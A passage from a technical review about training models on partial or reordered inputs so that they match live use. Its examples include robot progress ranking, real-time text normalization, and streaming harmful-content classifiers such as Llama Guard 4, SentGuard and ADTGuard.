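Irregular spacing and shuffling are both necessary, since removing either one destroys most of the model's ability to rank attempts. The evidence that the attention restriction is necessary is weaker. Removing it lowered the score by 0.093, about as much as removing an extra training task in which the model describes the video in words (0.082), so the drop need not come from a shortcut. When the researchers used the trained model with ordinary attention, which let each estimate draw on earlier ones again, it ranked attempts better than with the restriction, so the restriction seems to matter only during training.

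The shuffling result is an exception to the advice to make training resemble use. In use, the frames arrive in order, so shuffling makes the training data less realistic. It helps because it breaks the link between order and progress, which nearly always holds in the training clips but not when a robot fails. Training on many failed attempts might also break this link, but someone would have to collect and label them.

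### Classifiers for text that isn't finished

The end of a complete text is an obvious late feature. *Towards Efficient Simultaneous Inverse Text Normalization with Pretrained Text-to-Text Language Model* (2026) deals with software that turns spoken forms such as "twenty-five dollars" into "$25" while a person is still talking. In standard training, every input ends with a special marker, and the model learns to finish its output when the marker appears. In live use, it has to finish a phrase before any marker arrives. The remedy is to cut a share of the training inputs at random points and leave out their end markers. The matching outputs are cut at the same place but keep their own end markers.

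Classifiers that check language models' answers for harmful content face the same change when they move from finished answers to answers in progress. *ADTGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, had an F1 score of 0.924 on whole answers in one test set and 0.855 on answers checked as they appeared. On another test set, its score fell from 0.842 to 0.743. The training mismatch may not explain the whole gap, because an unfinished answer contains less information and repeated checks create more chances for a false alarm.

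A common fix is to train on complete texts first and then on partial ones. *SentGuard* (2026) does this with answers cut off after each sentence. *PrefixNLI* (2025) does it for a model that checks whether a summary agrees with its source, and reports that the second stage made the model more reliable on unfinished summaries. The texture experiments suggest that this order is safer than the reverse.

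Developers also have to decide how to label partial text. Suppose a source says that a company made a profit in 2024, and a summary says "The company made a profit in 2023". The first six words are consistent with the source. If developers copy the finished summary's label to every prefix, those six words are labeled as an error, and the model learns to forecast whether an error will follow. To train a model to detect an error only once it appears, developers need to label each prefix separately, as *PrefixNLI* and *SentGuard* do. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) deliberately chooses forecasting. It uses a language model to continue a partial answer in several ways and bases the label on how those continuations turn out. Because this takes a lot of computation, it labels the opening of a long answer densely and the rest more sparsely.

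Training a classifier on partial texts does not always make it worse on complete ones. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) trained language models to classify texts from four datasets after four tokens, 16 tokens and at the end. Its method also encourages predictions at successive tokens to agree. Accuracy improved most on short prefixes, but it also improved on complete texts, unlike in the ball-catching study.
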